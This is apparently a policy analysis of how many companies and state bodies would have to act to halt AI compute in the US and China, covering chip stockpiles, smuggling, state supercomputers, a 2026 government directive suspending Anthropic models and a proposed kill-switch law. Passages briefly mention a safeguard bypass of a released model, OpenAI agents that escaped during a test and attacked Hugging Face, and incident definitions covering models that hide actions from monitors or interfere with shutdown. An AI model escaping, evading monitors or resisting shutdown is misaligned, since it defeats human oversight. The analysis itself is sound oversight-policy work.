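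Companies also sometimes resell the chips they buy. Tencent and Alibaba bought a substantial number of H20s from ByteDance's stockpile, according to Chen in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. Some of the stockpile may not be running, because Chinese regulators reportedly told ByteDance that it could not use Nvidia chips in new data centers (Gill, 2025, *Bytedance Reportedly Tops Chinese Nvidia Chip Buyers*). Stored chips don't need to be halted, but a planner would want assurance from ByteDance that they will stay in storage.

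Alibaba and Baidu also make chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold about 470,000 (70,500 H100e), and Baidu's Kunlunxin has sold about 200,000 (25,800 H100e). Alibaba and Baidu may have kept most of these for their own data centers, but outside customers have some, so these totals are upper limits on how many of their own chips they hold.

| Company | Chips that the evidence ties to it inside China | H100e |
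|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | H20s, and perhaps the chips at Ulanqab | 95,000–160,000, or up to 280,000 with Ulanqab |
| Huawei | Horinger, and a similar or slightly larger site at Wuhu | 160,000–200,000 |
| Alibaba | Zhangbei, and up to 70,500 H100e of T-Head chips | 30,000–100,000 |
| Tencent | H20s bought in 2024 | About 35,000, plus later purchases |
| Baidu | Kunlunxin chips | Up to 26,000, plus any Nvidia chips |

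The rows add up to between 320,000 and 640,000 H100e, or 18 to 36 percent of the 1.8 million. Tencent and Baidu almost certainly own more than the table shows. China also bought about 217,000 H100e of older Nvidia chips before October 2023, and nobody has published how many each company bought. If the five companies bought all of them, their share would be only 30 to 48 percent.

Calls to the five companies would probably reach less than half of China's compute, unless those companies also own many of the untraced Ascend and smuggled chips. Part of the rest belongs to the state carriers and local government centers, and part to owners that no outsider has identified. Calls to five to seven US companies would reach 80 percent of American-owned compute.

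### Smuggled chips and their unknown owners

Smuggled chips provide about a quarter of the compute inside China by ChinaTalk's figures and about a third by Epoch AI's. A halt that stopped every legally bought and Chinese-made chip but no smuggled ones would cover only 65 to 75 percent of that compute. Large companies may own some of the smuggled chips, in which case contacting those companies would cover a larger share.

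Epoch AI estimated the quantity of diverted chips in two ways. The first used indictments and news investigations, which describe the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounted the doubtful allegations and scaled up the rest, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e. The second multiplied the number of resellers in the Chinese gray market, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by what each sells in a year, which gave 700,000 H100e. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

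About two-fifths of the alleged diversion involves Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of the chips. Epoch AI's model allowed for the possibility that none of them went to China, so clearing Megaspeed would lower the estimate by less than two-fifths.

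Trade records suggest that a lot of smuggling goes undetected. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion corresponds to about 141,000. For 2026, Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in public trade statistics. That would be about 620,000 H100e if all of it were AI servers at the same prices, but some of it is probably ordinary servers, which fall under the same customs code.

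The buyers are a mixed group. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found in government procurement records that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without the usual credentials supplied the chips as part of larger contracts. A broker arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for an electrical appliance maker. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, the AI lab Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary. Moonshot disputes the documents.

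Chinese labs would know whose servers they use, so asking them to name their suppliers might identify owners that are missing from chip sales data and that planners would not think to call, such as a drone distributor. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so the owners have more reason to hide from American investigators than from Chinese ones.

The number of such owners depends on how many chips each has. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips by the end of 2025. There would be about 230 owners if they averaged 2,000 chips (around 2,800 H100e) each, and fewer than 50 if they averaged 10,000. Reporters have heard of companies ordering 200 to 300 chips at a time, and one vendor described an order of 2,000. Some buyers expected much larger quantities. Plans for 39 data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, together called for more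 than 115,000 restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

### Independent hosts

VNET, GDS and Chindata are three of the independent companies that run data centers for Chinese internet companies, much as converted miners do for American neoclouds. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, which describes the situation in about 2024, places several of their sites near Beijing. GDS had a facility in Zhangbei County, where Alibaba has its own. In Huailai County, farther south and just across the border from Beijing, Chindata ran data centers near Tencent's, and VNET was building one.

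Except for the estimate at Ulanqab, the amount of AI compute these hosts hold is unknown. Many of their buildings may contain only ordinary servers. Even at Horinger, a campus that Huawei advertises for AI, Cottier and Bye excluded a whole zone because its buildings had too little cooling.

Chindata earned most of its revenue from ByteDance. If ByteDance agreed to a halt, its chips in Chindata's buildings would stop too, so a planner would need to call Chindata separately only if ByteDance refused. No outside source has confirmed who VNET's customer at Ulanqab is. VNET knows who the customer is and may be able to cut the power or cooling itself, so a planner should call it at the same time as ByteDance.

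Adding the three hosts raises the list of private Chinese companies from five to eight. As with the American landlords, the longer list covers few additional chips. The exception is Ulanqab, where calling VNET could still reach 123,000 H100e if the guess about ByteDance is wrong.

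## How much AI compute do state bodies own, and do they count as one actor?

The US Department of Energy controls about 115,000 to 140,000 H100e, roughly 1 percent of what the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025. Chinese state bodies probably own more, very roughly 350,000 to 540,000 H100e, or a fifth to a third of the compute inside China. The Energy Department can reasonably count as one actor. China's state bodies all answer to the central government in some way, but they have separate managers and budgets, so it is better to count them as about 33 actors than as one.

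### The Energy Department's machines

The department's national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. These machines mostly simulate things like the climate, fusion and nuclear weapons, but the newer ones use the same kinds of chips as AI data centers.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | H100e | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, California | — | 44,000 | By March 2025 |
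| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | — | About 31,000 | By June 2026 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | — | Up to 30,000 | 2022 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10,000 | November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 23,000 | Expected in the first half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 227,000 | No date |

The El Capitan figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which puts the machine at 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, which had 200,000 H100s and H200s at the time. The estimates for Aurora and Frontier scale El Capitan's figure by each machine's score on a benchmark that mixes high- and low-precision arithmetic. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOPS, Aurora 11.6 and Frontier 11.4, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) in the Russian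 computing magazine Открытые системы. The estimate for Frontier is probably too high, because its older chips run no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

The newer machines are easier to convert to H100e. Lux can reach 20 exaFLOPS at 8-bit precision, or about 10,000 H100e. The conversion factor for Equinox and Solstice comes from Epoch AI, which counts 300,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips as 680,000 H100e in its cluster data.

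The first four machines add up to about 115,000 H100e. Equinox brings the total to about 138,000 if it arrived when NVIDIA (2025) expected. Together, they have less than a tenth of the compute at Colossus 2.

None of the operating government machines in the table reaches 100,000 H100e, so a halt on frontier training could leave them all off its first list. Solstice would reach that level, but ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gives no date for it. A stricter halt would have to include the existing machines, since El Capitan has more than twice the roughly 17,000 H100e that Meituan used to train its large model.

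The total also leaves out any computers that the armed forces own. El Capitan is the closest to a military machine in the table, since Livermore designs nuclear weapons. ANS's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* reports that the part of the Energy Department responsible for those weapons has also been choosing partners for AI supercomputers. Secret machines can be missing from public rankings because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers depends on voluntary submissions.

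The University of Texas at Austin runs Horizon, which *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) describes as the country's most powerful academic supercomputer. The National Science Foundation funds it, so a call to the Energy Department wouldn't reach it.

### Who can switch off a laboratory's machine

The staff who could stop these machines mostly work for contractors. UT-Battelle manages Oak Ridge for the Department of Energy, according to OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). OLCF, the laboratory's computing center, operates Lux for the department. Other contractors manage Livermore and Argonne.

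Lux opened in November as the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the department's program for applying AI to science, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026). The scheduling programs Slurm and Kubernetes assign its jobs to servers, so an administrator could presumably close the queue and end the running jobs without cutting the power.

AMD makes the chips in Lux and is paying for part of the machine. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year (one node-hour is one server for one hour) go to the Genesis Mission. OLCF reserves the other half for paying users, including AMD, which will use some of the time for testing and make some available to partners. OLCF calls AMD a co-investor, which doesn't establish who legally owns the chips. Ownership hardly matters for a halt, because the laboratory controls the chips either way. AMD and its partners would lose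 computing time they had paid for, but they don't appear able to keep Lux running.

Solstice could be harder to classify. Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer* reports that the department will build it under a partnership that includes "industry investments and use cases". If Oracle ends up running the servers, the call should go to Oracle, which is already on the list. Oracle is also giving the department's scientists access to other Nvidia chips, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Those chips count as Oracle's. Electronics360 reports that Discovery, due at Oak Ridge in 2028, follows the department's traditional procurement model, which should make its ownership clearer.

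### How companies overtook governments

In 2019 a government planning a halt could have started with its own machines. The leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, each with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading one when it began operating. Companies owned less than 40 percent of these systems' total performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and systems with mixed ownership made up the rest.

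The largest company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the largest public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, the largest public system would have fallen from 22 percent of the largest company system's compute in March 2025 to about 12 percent by November 2026. The actual gap is wider, since El Capitan has about 3 percent of Colossus 2's compute, and even Solstice would have only 15 percent.

The public share of 15 percent is probably much too high. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz and colleagues think it covers government machines much better than company ones. If it included every public machine, public bodies would own only 1.5 to 3 percent of the world total (15 percent of 10 to 20 percent). It is much more certain that 15 percent is too high than by how much, because counting the systems that companies keep secret would raise the private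 share.

The study counts a system as private if a company owns it, which presumably includes systems owned by China's state-owned carriers. A planner interested in what governments can control would want to count those as state systems instead.

### State compute in China

State-owned AI compute in China is spread across the three carriers, the national supercomputing centers, and computing centers that cities and provinces have set up, often through companies they own. Nobody publishes a total in comparable units, but there are two rough ways to estimate one.

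*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and SCSP, a nonprofit focused on US competitiveness, identified 106 AI data centers operating by March 2025. The 94 whose capacity it found totaled just over 350 exaFLOPS, which is about 350,000 H100e at 16-bit precision. This figure is doubtful as a measure of state compute because Strider could not always tell which precision a center was using, counted some phased projects at their full planned size, and included privately owned centers. Centers that opened later would add to the total.

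State bodies' compute can also be estimated from the supply of Chinese chips. Beijing has barred foreign AI chips from data centers with any state funding, according to Quartz, and Tao adds that some projects already under way must replace theirs. State centers should therefore hold mostly Chinese chips, apart from older stock. China had about 904,000 H100e of Chinese chips at the end of 2025. The private companies and sites already described account for about 365,000 of that, if Huawei's Wuhu campus had around 100,000 by then. State bodies could have at most roughly the remaining 540,000, and other private buyers must own some of that.

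The carriers' share is even less certain. Hanso lists all three among the largest investors in Eastern Data, Western Compute, the national program to move computing to China's cheaper inland regions. If they own a third to a half of the state's compute, which is a guess, they have about 120,000 to 270,000 H100e, or 40,000 to 90,000 each. Each carrier would then be in about the same range as Alibaba, so leaving them off a Chinese call list would be a serious omission.

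China had 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023, but they matter less for AI than they appear to. LineShine, at the Shenzhen center, topped the TOP500 list in June and November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), but that list ranks computers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI rarely needs. Based on the specifications in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine uses about 45,000 general-purpose processors with 304 cores each. Its 64-bit peak is 2.7 exaFLOPS. If its speed doubles each time the precision halves, it would reach about 22 exaFLOPS at 8 bits, or 11,000 H100e, about the same as Lux.

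The categories also overlap. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that one newcomer to the November list is a China Telecom cloud supercomputer with accelerators from the Chinese chip maker MetaX. A planner who contacted only the national centers would miss this machine.

### What the counts of Chinese centers include

According to a government-affiliated analyst, more than 250 Chinese AI data centers had been built or were under construction by mid-2024. Strider could identify 207 by March 2025, including 101 that had been announced but were not yet operating. Forty-four centers opened in 2024, up from 15 the year before. If openings continued at the 2024 pace, about 180 centers would be operating now, but weak demand may have slowed construction.

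Strider's much larger figure of 856 organizations is a poor guide to how many actors a halt must reach. It starts with 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers (228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes), then adds the companies' direct parents. The counting rule treats a subsidiary and its parent as one actor, so adding parents should lower the count. Many suppliers can probably be dropped too, because a company that sold a center its chips usually can't turn them off.

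Most of the centers are small. The 94 with known capacity average 3.7 exaFLOPS, or about 3,700 H100e at 16 bits. At most 17 could have 20,000 H100e or more, since 18 centers that size would exceed the combined total of all 94. By the same reasoning, at most three could have 100,000 or more, and there may well be none that large.

Many also seem to be underused. In the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, customers were using only 34 to 41 percent of the server racks, according to a Beijing industry association that Hanso cites. The association also found that many western centers mainly store data. But an unused rack may be empty, so these figures don't show how many AI chips are idle. A planner would need to know that number, because a halt has to cover idle chips too.

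Joint ventures make it harder to know whom to call, although reaching one party able to shut down each site would be enough. Alibaba and China Telecom opened a cluster of 10,000 Alibaba chips in Shaoguan, in southern China, and expect to expand it to 100,000. At 0.15 H100e per chip, the average for Alibaba's chips so far, that is about 1,500 H100e now and 15,000 later. It is unclear from the public announcement which company runs the servers, but either might be able to stop them. The computing center in Chengdu was founded by Huawei and two state-owned companies. An underwater center off Hainan also has three founders, including one owned by the provincial government.

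### One owner, many managers

The Chinese state arguably counts as one actor because it owns the carriers, appoints provincial leaders, and sets national policy for data centers. The National Data Administration, a central agency, coordinates much of the inland computing program. Central instructions can also change what companies do. For example, Beijing has told Alibaba and other large technology firms to stop buying Nvidia chips.

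Alibaba, though, is a private company. If following Beijing's instructions made an organization part of the same actor, then Alibaba, Tencent, China Telecom and nearly everyone else with AI chips in China would count as one actor. A planner could then no longer use the count to work out how many people have to act in the first hour of a halt, which is a separate question from who can lawfully order whom.

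There is good evidence that officials below the central government make separate decisions. Provincial officials lead the groups in charge of construction in Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences complained that some local governments had rushed to overbuild without a clear plan for using the capacity. Such overbuilding would be unlikely under tight central control.

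The technical links between centers are also weak. Centers use different chips and operating systems, and the Beijing association says a lack of national technical guidance has held back a common scheduler for assigning work to them. So an official probably couldn't end every job from one central control room. The National Data Administration expects to complete the main national data infrastructure by 2029, and a common scheduler might make that possible.

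Even one location can have many state owners. Hanso's list of investors in the Horinger cluster includes all three carriers and three state-owned banks, alongside Huawei. If China Mobile decided to stop its servers there, that would not stop the Agricultural Bank's servers.

| What counts as one actor | Energy Department | Chinese state bodies |
|---|---|---|
| A common owner | 1 | 1 |
| A body with its own management | 3 laboratories | 3 carriers and 30 provincial-level governments |
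| A separate site | 3 | 106 in March 2025, perhaps 180 now |
| Any organization involved | — | 318, or 856 with parent companies |

The second row fits the counting rule best for China. Each of the three carriers can presumably stop its own centers independently, and a provincial government can put pressure on the cities and local companies under it. Strider found at least one AI data center in every mainland region except Tibet, which gives 30 provincial-level governments. Adding the carriers brings the total to 33, which is a little low because it leaves out the banks and any universities that run their own machines. It could also be too low if provinces have little control over centers that their cities own.

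The first row is more reasonable for the Energy Department, because it is a single agency that deals directly with the contractors at three laboratories and could have all three on one call. If the contractors had to agree separately, the American count would rise by only two.

A planner in China could start with 13 of the 33 actors. The three carriers should come first, since each probably has more compute than most provinces' centers put together. The governments of the ten regions that contain more than half of the centers Strider identified should come next. The other 20 provincial governments could wait unless the halt also had to reach small clusters.

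## Can one government order replace many separate decisions?

One government order can replace many separate decisions to halt, but each company still has to carry it out. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and within five hours the company had withdrawn both models for all users. No American law written for AI lets officials order chip owners to stop their servers, though, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would probably not cover Oracle and CoreWeave. Chinese officials have broader powers, but dozens of organizations would still have to act on their order.

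### Deciding and executing

Halting about 80 percent of American-owned AI compute requires action by five to seven chip owners. A government order lets one official make the decision, so nobody has to persuade each owner separately. The same five to seven owners still have to carry out the halt, because the Commerce Secretary has no direct access to the servers of companies such as Google.

This works only if the official has the authority to issue the order, the owners obey before they argue about it in court, and each owner is able to stop its own part. An owner that might refuse is still a decision-maker, so

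independent decisions = officials who must approve the order + recipients who may refuse it.

An order's coverage also depends on the size of any recipient that refuses. At the end of 2025, an order to the five hyperscalers would have covered 71 percent of the world's AI compute, or 46 percent if Google alone had refused.

Suppose each of seven owners has a 70 percent chance of halting within hours if asked, and a 95 percent chance if the government orders it. If the owners act independently, all seven halt 8 percent of the time when asked (0.7⁷) and 70 percent of the time when ordered (0.95⁷). If the government has an 80 percent chance of issuing the order in time, the overall chance of success falls to about 56 percent. These numbers are invented, and real owners would watch one another, so a request might do better than 8 percent once the first two or three had agreed. But the gap is wide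 enough that a planner could accept some delay to get an order.

An order also helps owners that want to stop but are afraid to. Leases and cloud contracts often make an exception for legal orders, which protects a company like CoreWeave from its customers' claims. If every competitor gets the same order at the same time, no lab has to worry about being the only one to stop.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

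Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it chips, told officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

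| Date and time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 11, night | Amazon shares its report with the administration |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to pull the model, without success |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | By an Anthropic source's account, the government gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The written directive arrives |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
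| June 26 | The government lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The 90-minute deadline was therefore given by telephone, and Anthropic kept the models online after it passed. Once the company had a written order, it took a little over four and a half hours to comply.

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company privately that it needs a license for certain exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if it didn't (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public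 comment period that a new regulation needs (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order allowed Americans to keep using them. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives that as the reason for the full suspension. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night to say the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

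Very few people had to make the decision. Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that "is informed" letters don't require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

Restoring the models took many more people. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Security Agency judged its first fixes inadequate. Agency heads then approved the changes one by one. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of organizations. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after it went offline, and Anthropic had to re-enable it separately on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft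 clouds. Chip owners who lose money every day their servers are off would want to know in advance who can end a compute halt.

The episode is good evidence that an order changes what a company does. Anthropic turned down a request and obeyed an order on the same day, though its view of the danger hadn't changed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed minor, but said it was complying.

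### From one company to ten chip owners

The directive is much weaker evidence about chip owners. It applied to two models, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the company could keep using its chips. An order to ten owners would mean ten letters and ten shutdowns, and the halt would be complete only when the slowest owner had finished. Most of the compute covered by the order might stop sooner if the largest owners acted quickly.

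Ten recipients would also have to verify that the order was real. Perez warns that if a system obeys anyone who makes a plausible request, hijacking it is as easy as halting it, and argues for authenticating every stop command. Anthropic's chief executive could call the Commerce Secretary to check, but the night shift at a smaller cloud company probably couldn't, so the government would need to agree on contacts and codes with recipients beforehand.

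A cloud company might also respond differently to the same wording. A company that rents out whole clusters has far fewer customers than Anthropic and knows which of them are foreign companies. It would have trouble with the foreign employees of its American customers, but it could at least try to cut off some customers and keep the rest.

The legal basis is a larger problem. Commerce relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly objects that someone who sends a prompt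 receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. It considers sanctions law an even weaker basis. Rozenshtein, by contrast, finds the authority at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology.

Even the sympathetic reading of the law gives the government little authority to halt compute. If Google uses American staff to train a model in Oklahoma for an American customer, nothing crosses a border and no foreigner receives anything, so an order to stop that run would need a different law.

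Nobody knows how the courts would have ruled on the June directive. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and the case ended after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit came 11 days after the order, too late to affect a halt that has to happen within hours. But a cloud company has many customers with large contracts, and any of them could ask a judge for emergency relief, so a halt lasting weeks would probably have to survive such requests.

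As a chip owner, Amazon could have stopped roughly half of Anthropic's compute by itself at the end of 2025. When it became worried about Anthropic's models, it called the government, and none of the reporting suggests that it threatened to cut off the servers. Amazon may have thought the problem too small for that, or may not have wanted to break a contract with a company it partly owns. Either way, a planner shouldn't assume that chip owners will act against a big customer without an order.

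One order can influence companies that don't receive it. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of its next model to a small group of partners at the government's request, though under protest, according to Perez. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". That knowledge might make other companies quicker to agree in an emergency. But delaying a launch costs much less than emptying a working data center, so OpenAI's response is only weak evidence of how companies would respond to a compute halt.

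### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would reach

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic episode, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

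The bill covers a company that operates a powerful AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others as a hosted service or through a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. A system counts as powerful if developing it took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about three weeks on 100,000 H100s.

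Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but could decide without their consent. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so the company would still have to comply in the meantime.

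The maximum fine is $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so a $20 million daily fine would ruin it. A company with $20 billion a year in AI revenue takes in about $55 million a day and could pay the fine and keep running. The Attorney General could also take it to court.

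Perez criticizes the bill for reacting to a completed incident rather than imminent harm. That is true of the part of the "covered incident" definition that requires ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But the definition also includes a model hiding its actions from a monitor, interfering with a shutdown or pursuing a goal nobody intended, and any of these could happen well before anyone is hurt. The exception for "structured testing" may be a bigger problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test when they escaped, so OpenAI could have argued that the incident didn't count.

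The number of companies the bill would reach depends mostly on how regulators interpret "a system that incorporates such technology". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs.

| Companies | Would the bill cover them? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Almost certainly |
| Meta and SpaceXAI | Probably, if they earn $500 million from their models |
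| Microsoft and Amazon | Probably, because they sell access to other labs' models |
| Software companies with products built on these models | Some, if their revenue is high enough |
| Oracle and CoreWeave | Probably not, if they mainly rent out servers |
| Core Scientific, TeraWulf and other site hosts | No |

The best estimate is five to seven companies, with a low of three and a high of perhaps a dozen if many software companies qualify. The Secretary would revise the definitions every year, so the number could change without a new law.

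The bill is not a compute halt, even though five of the seven also own many chips. Google would have to stop its covered models but could keep running the same chips for search, advertising and its cloud customers. The bill doesn't name chip owners or site hosts, and none of the four abilities concerns the servers themselves. The milder measures that regulators must consider include limiting the compute a company allocates to a model, which is the closest the bill comes to controlling hardware.

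It is also unclear whether the bill would stop training. A lab that shuts a system down would presumably also stop training it, but the four abilities mainly concern models already in use, and a new model might not be covered until its development had cost more than $100 million. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have explicitly required developers to be able to stop the training run as well as the finished model. Perez notes that it extended this duty to operators of computing clusters in some circumstances. It would therefore have applied to at least some chip owners.

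### The bills in Congress in December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act has not become law. When Perez wrote in October, it had one cosponsor and the House had referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. Congress has since turned to broader bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of December 4: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

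The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts also concern models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which could prevent a launch but wouldn't by itself stop a training run or clear the workloads from a data center. According to Policy Gradients, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the government, in some circumstances, suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. Suspending development would cover training, so if that power survives in the revised bill, it would be more useful than the AI Kill Switch Act for halting frontier training, though the order would still go to the developer.

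### Seven binding instruments out of forty

The United States isn't the only country without a clear power over chips. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from several countries and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean law apply to an AI system while it is running. None of the forty covers servers, chips or the power supply.

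Some of the seven are also narrow, even though they are binding. California's law gives a developer 96 hours to revoke the license of a business that has disabled the labels on AI-generated content. The older Korean law comes closer to an emergency power, since the head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. But it doesn't specify which agency should act, and the recipient of an order can decline for good cause.

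The survey probably understates governments' power, because Perez included only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. That leaves out export controls, telecom law, emergency powers and electricity regulation. The June directive was an export control measure, and it worked. In a real emergency, a government would look through all its laws and might well act on a legal basis that a court later rejected.

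Missing authority is a common reason that nobody stops a harmful AI system. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,200 reported incidents of AI harm. In 632 of them, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 and the technical means in 126. However, of the 35 of these cases that involved autonomous systems, 30 lacked the technical means. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, so they are weak evidence about data centers, where operators can already end jobs and cut power.

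Perez proposes an emergency power that would let an agency order compute providers to interrupt specified AI activity. Each order would need stated reasons, an expiry date, conditions for restarting and quick review. Under such a law, one decision in Washington could cover all seven of the largest American compute owners, although Perez proposes narrower orders that spare other users.

Naming the official who makes that decision would help. A June 2026 executive order on AI gives security tasks to five officials without naming a lead. Axios reports that when the government stopped Anthropic's models, the Treasury Secretary was the first official to hear from Amazon and the National Cyber Director joined the talks. Both are among the five, so Perez goes too far in writing that none of them was involved, although neither issued the order.

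### Chinese powers to suspend services

The two sets of Chinese rules in Perez's survey cover services. The 2023 measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other departments, let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a problem or the circumstances are serious. The second set, which took effect in July 2026, applies to AI services that imitate human companions. Under these rules, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service without waiting for an order, and regulators can order a stop if the provider refuses to make corrections.

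Perez stresses that several departments enforce the 2023 measures under five separate statutes, and that suspension follows a series of warnings and orders to correct. An exception for serious circumstances might let regulators skip those steps in an emergency. Even then, the order would go to the company offering the service and wouldn't clearly cover a lab's private training run or the China Mobile data center that houses the chips.

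China's more general Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, goes further. It allows temporary restrictions on network communications in particular regions during major security incidents if the State Council, the country's cabinet, decides on or approves them. The national emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents, also from 2017, gives the Cyberspace Administration the coordinating role and makes the industry ministry, the police and other bodies responsible for incidents in their own fields. So the State Council would probably authorize a large shutdown, the Cyberspace Administration would coordinate it, and the industry ministry would pass instructions to the telecom companies.

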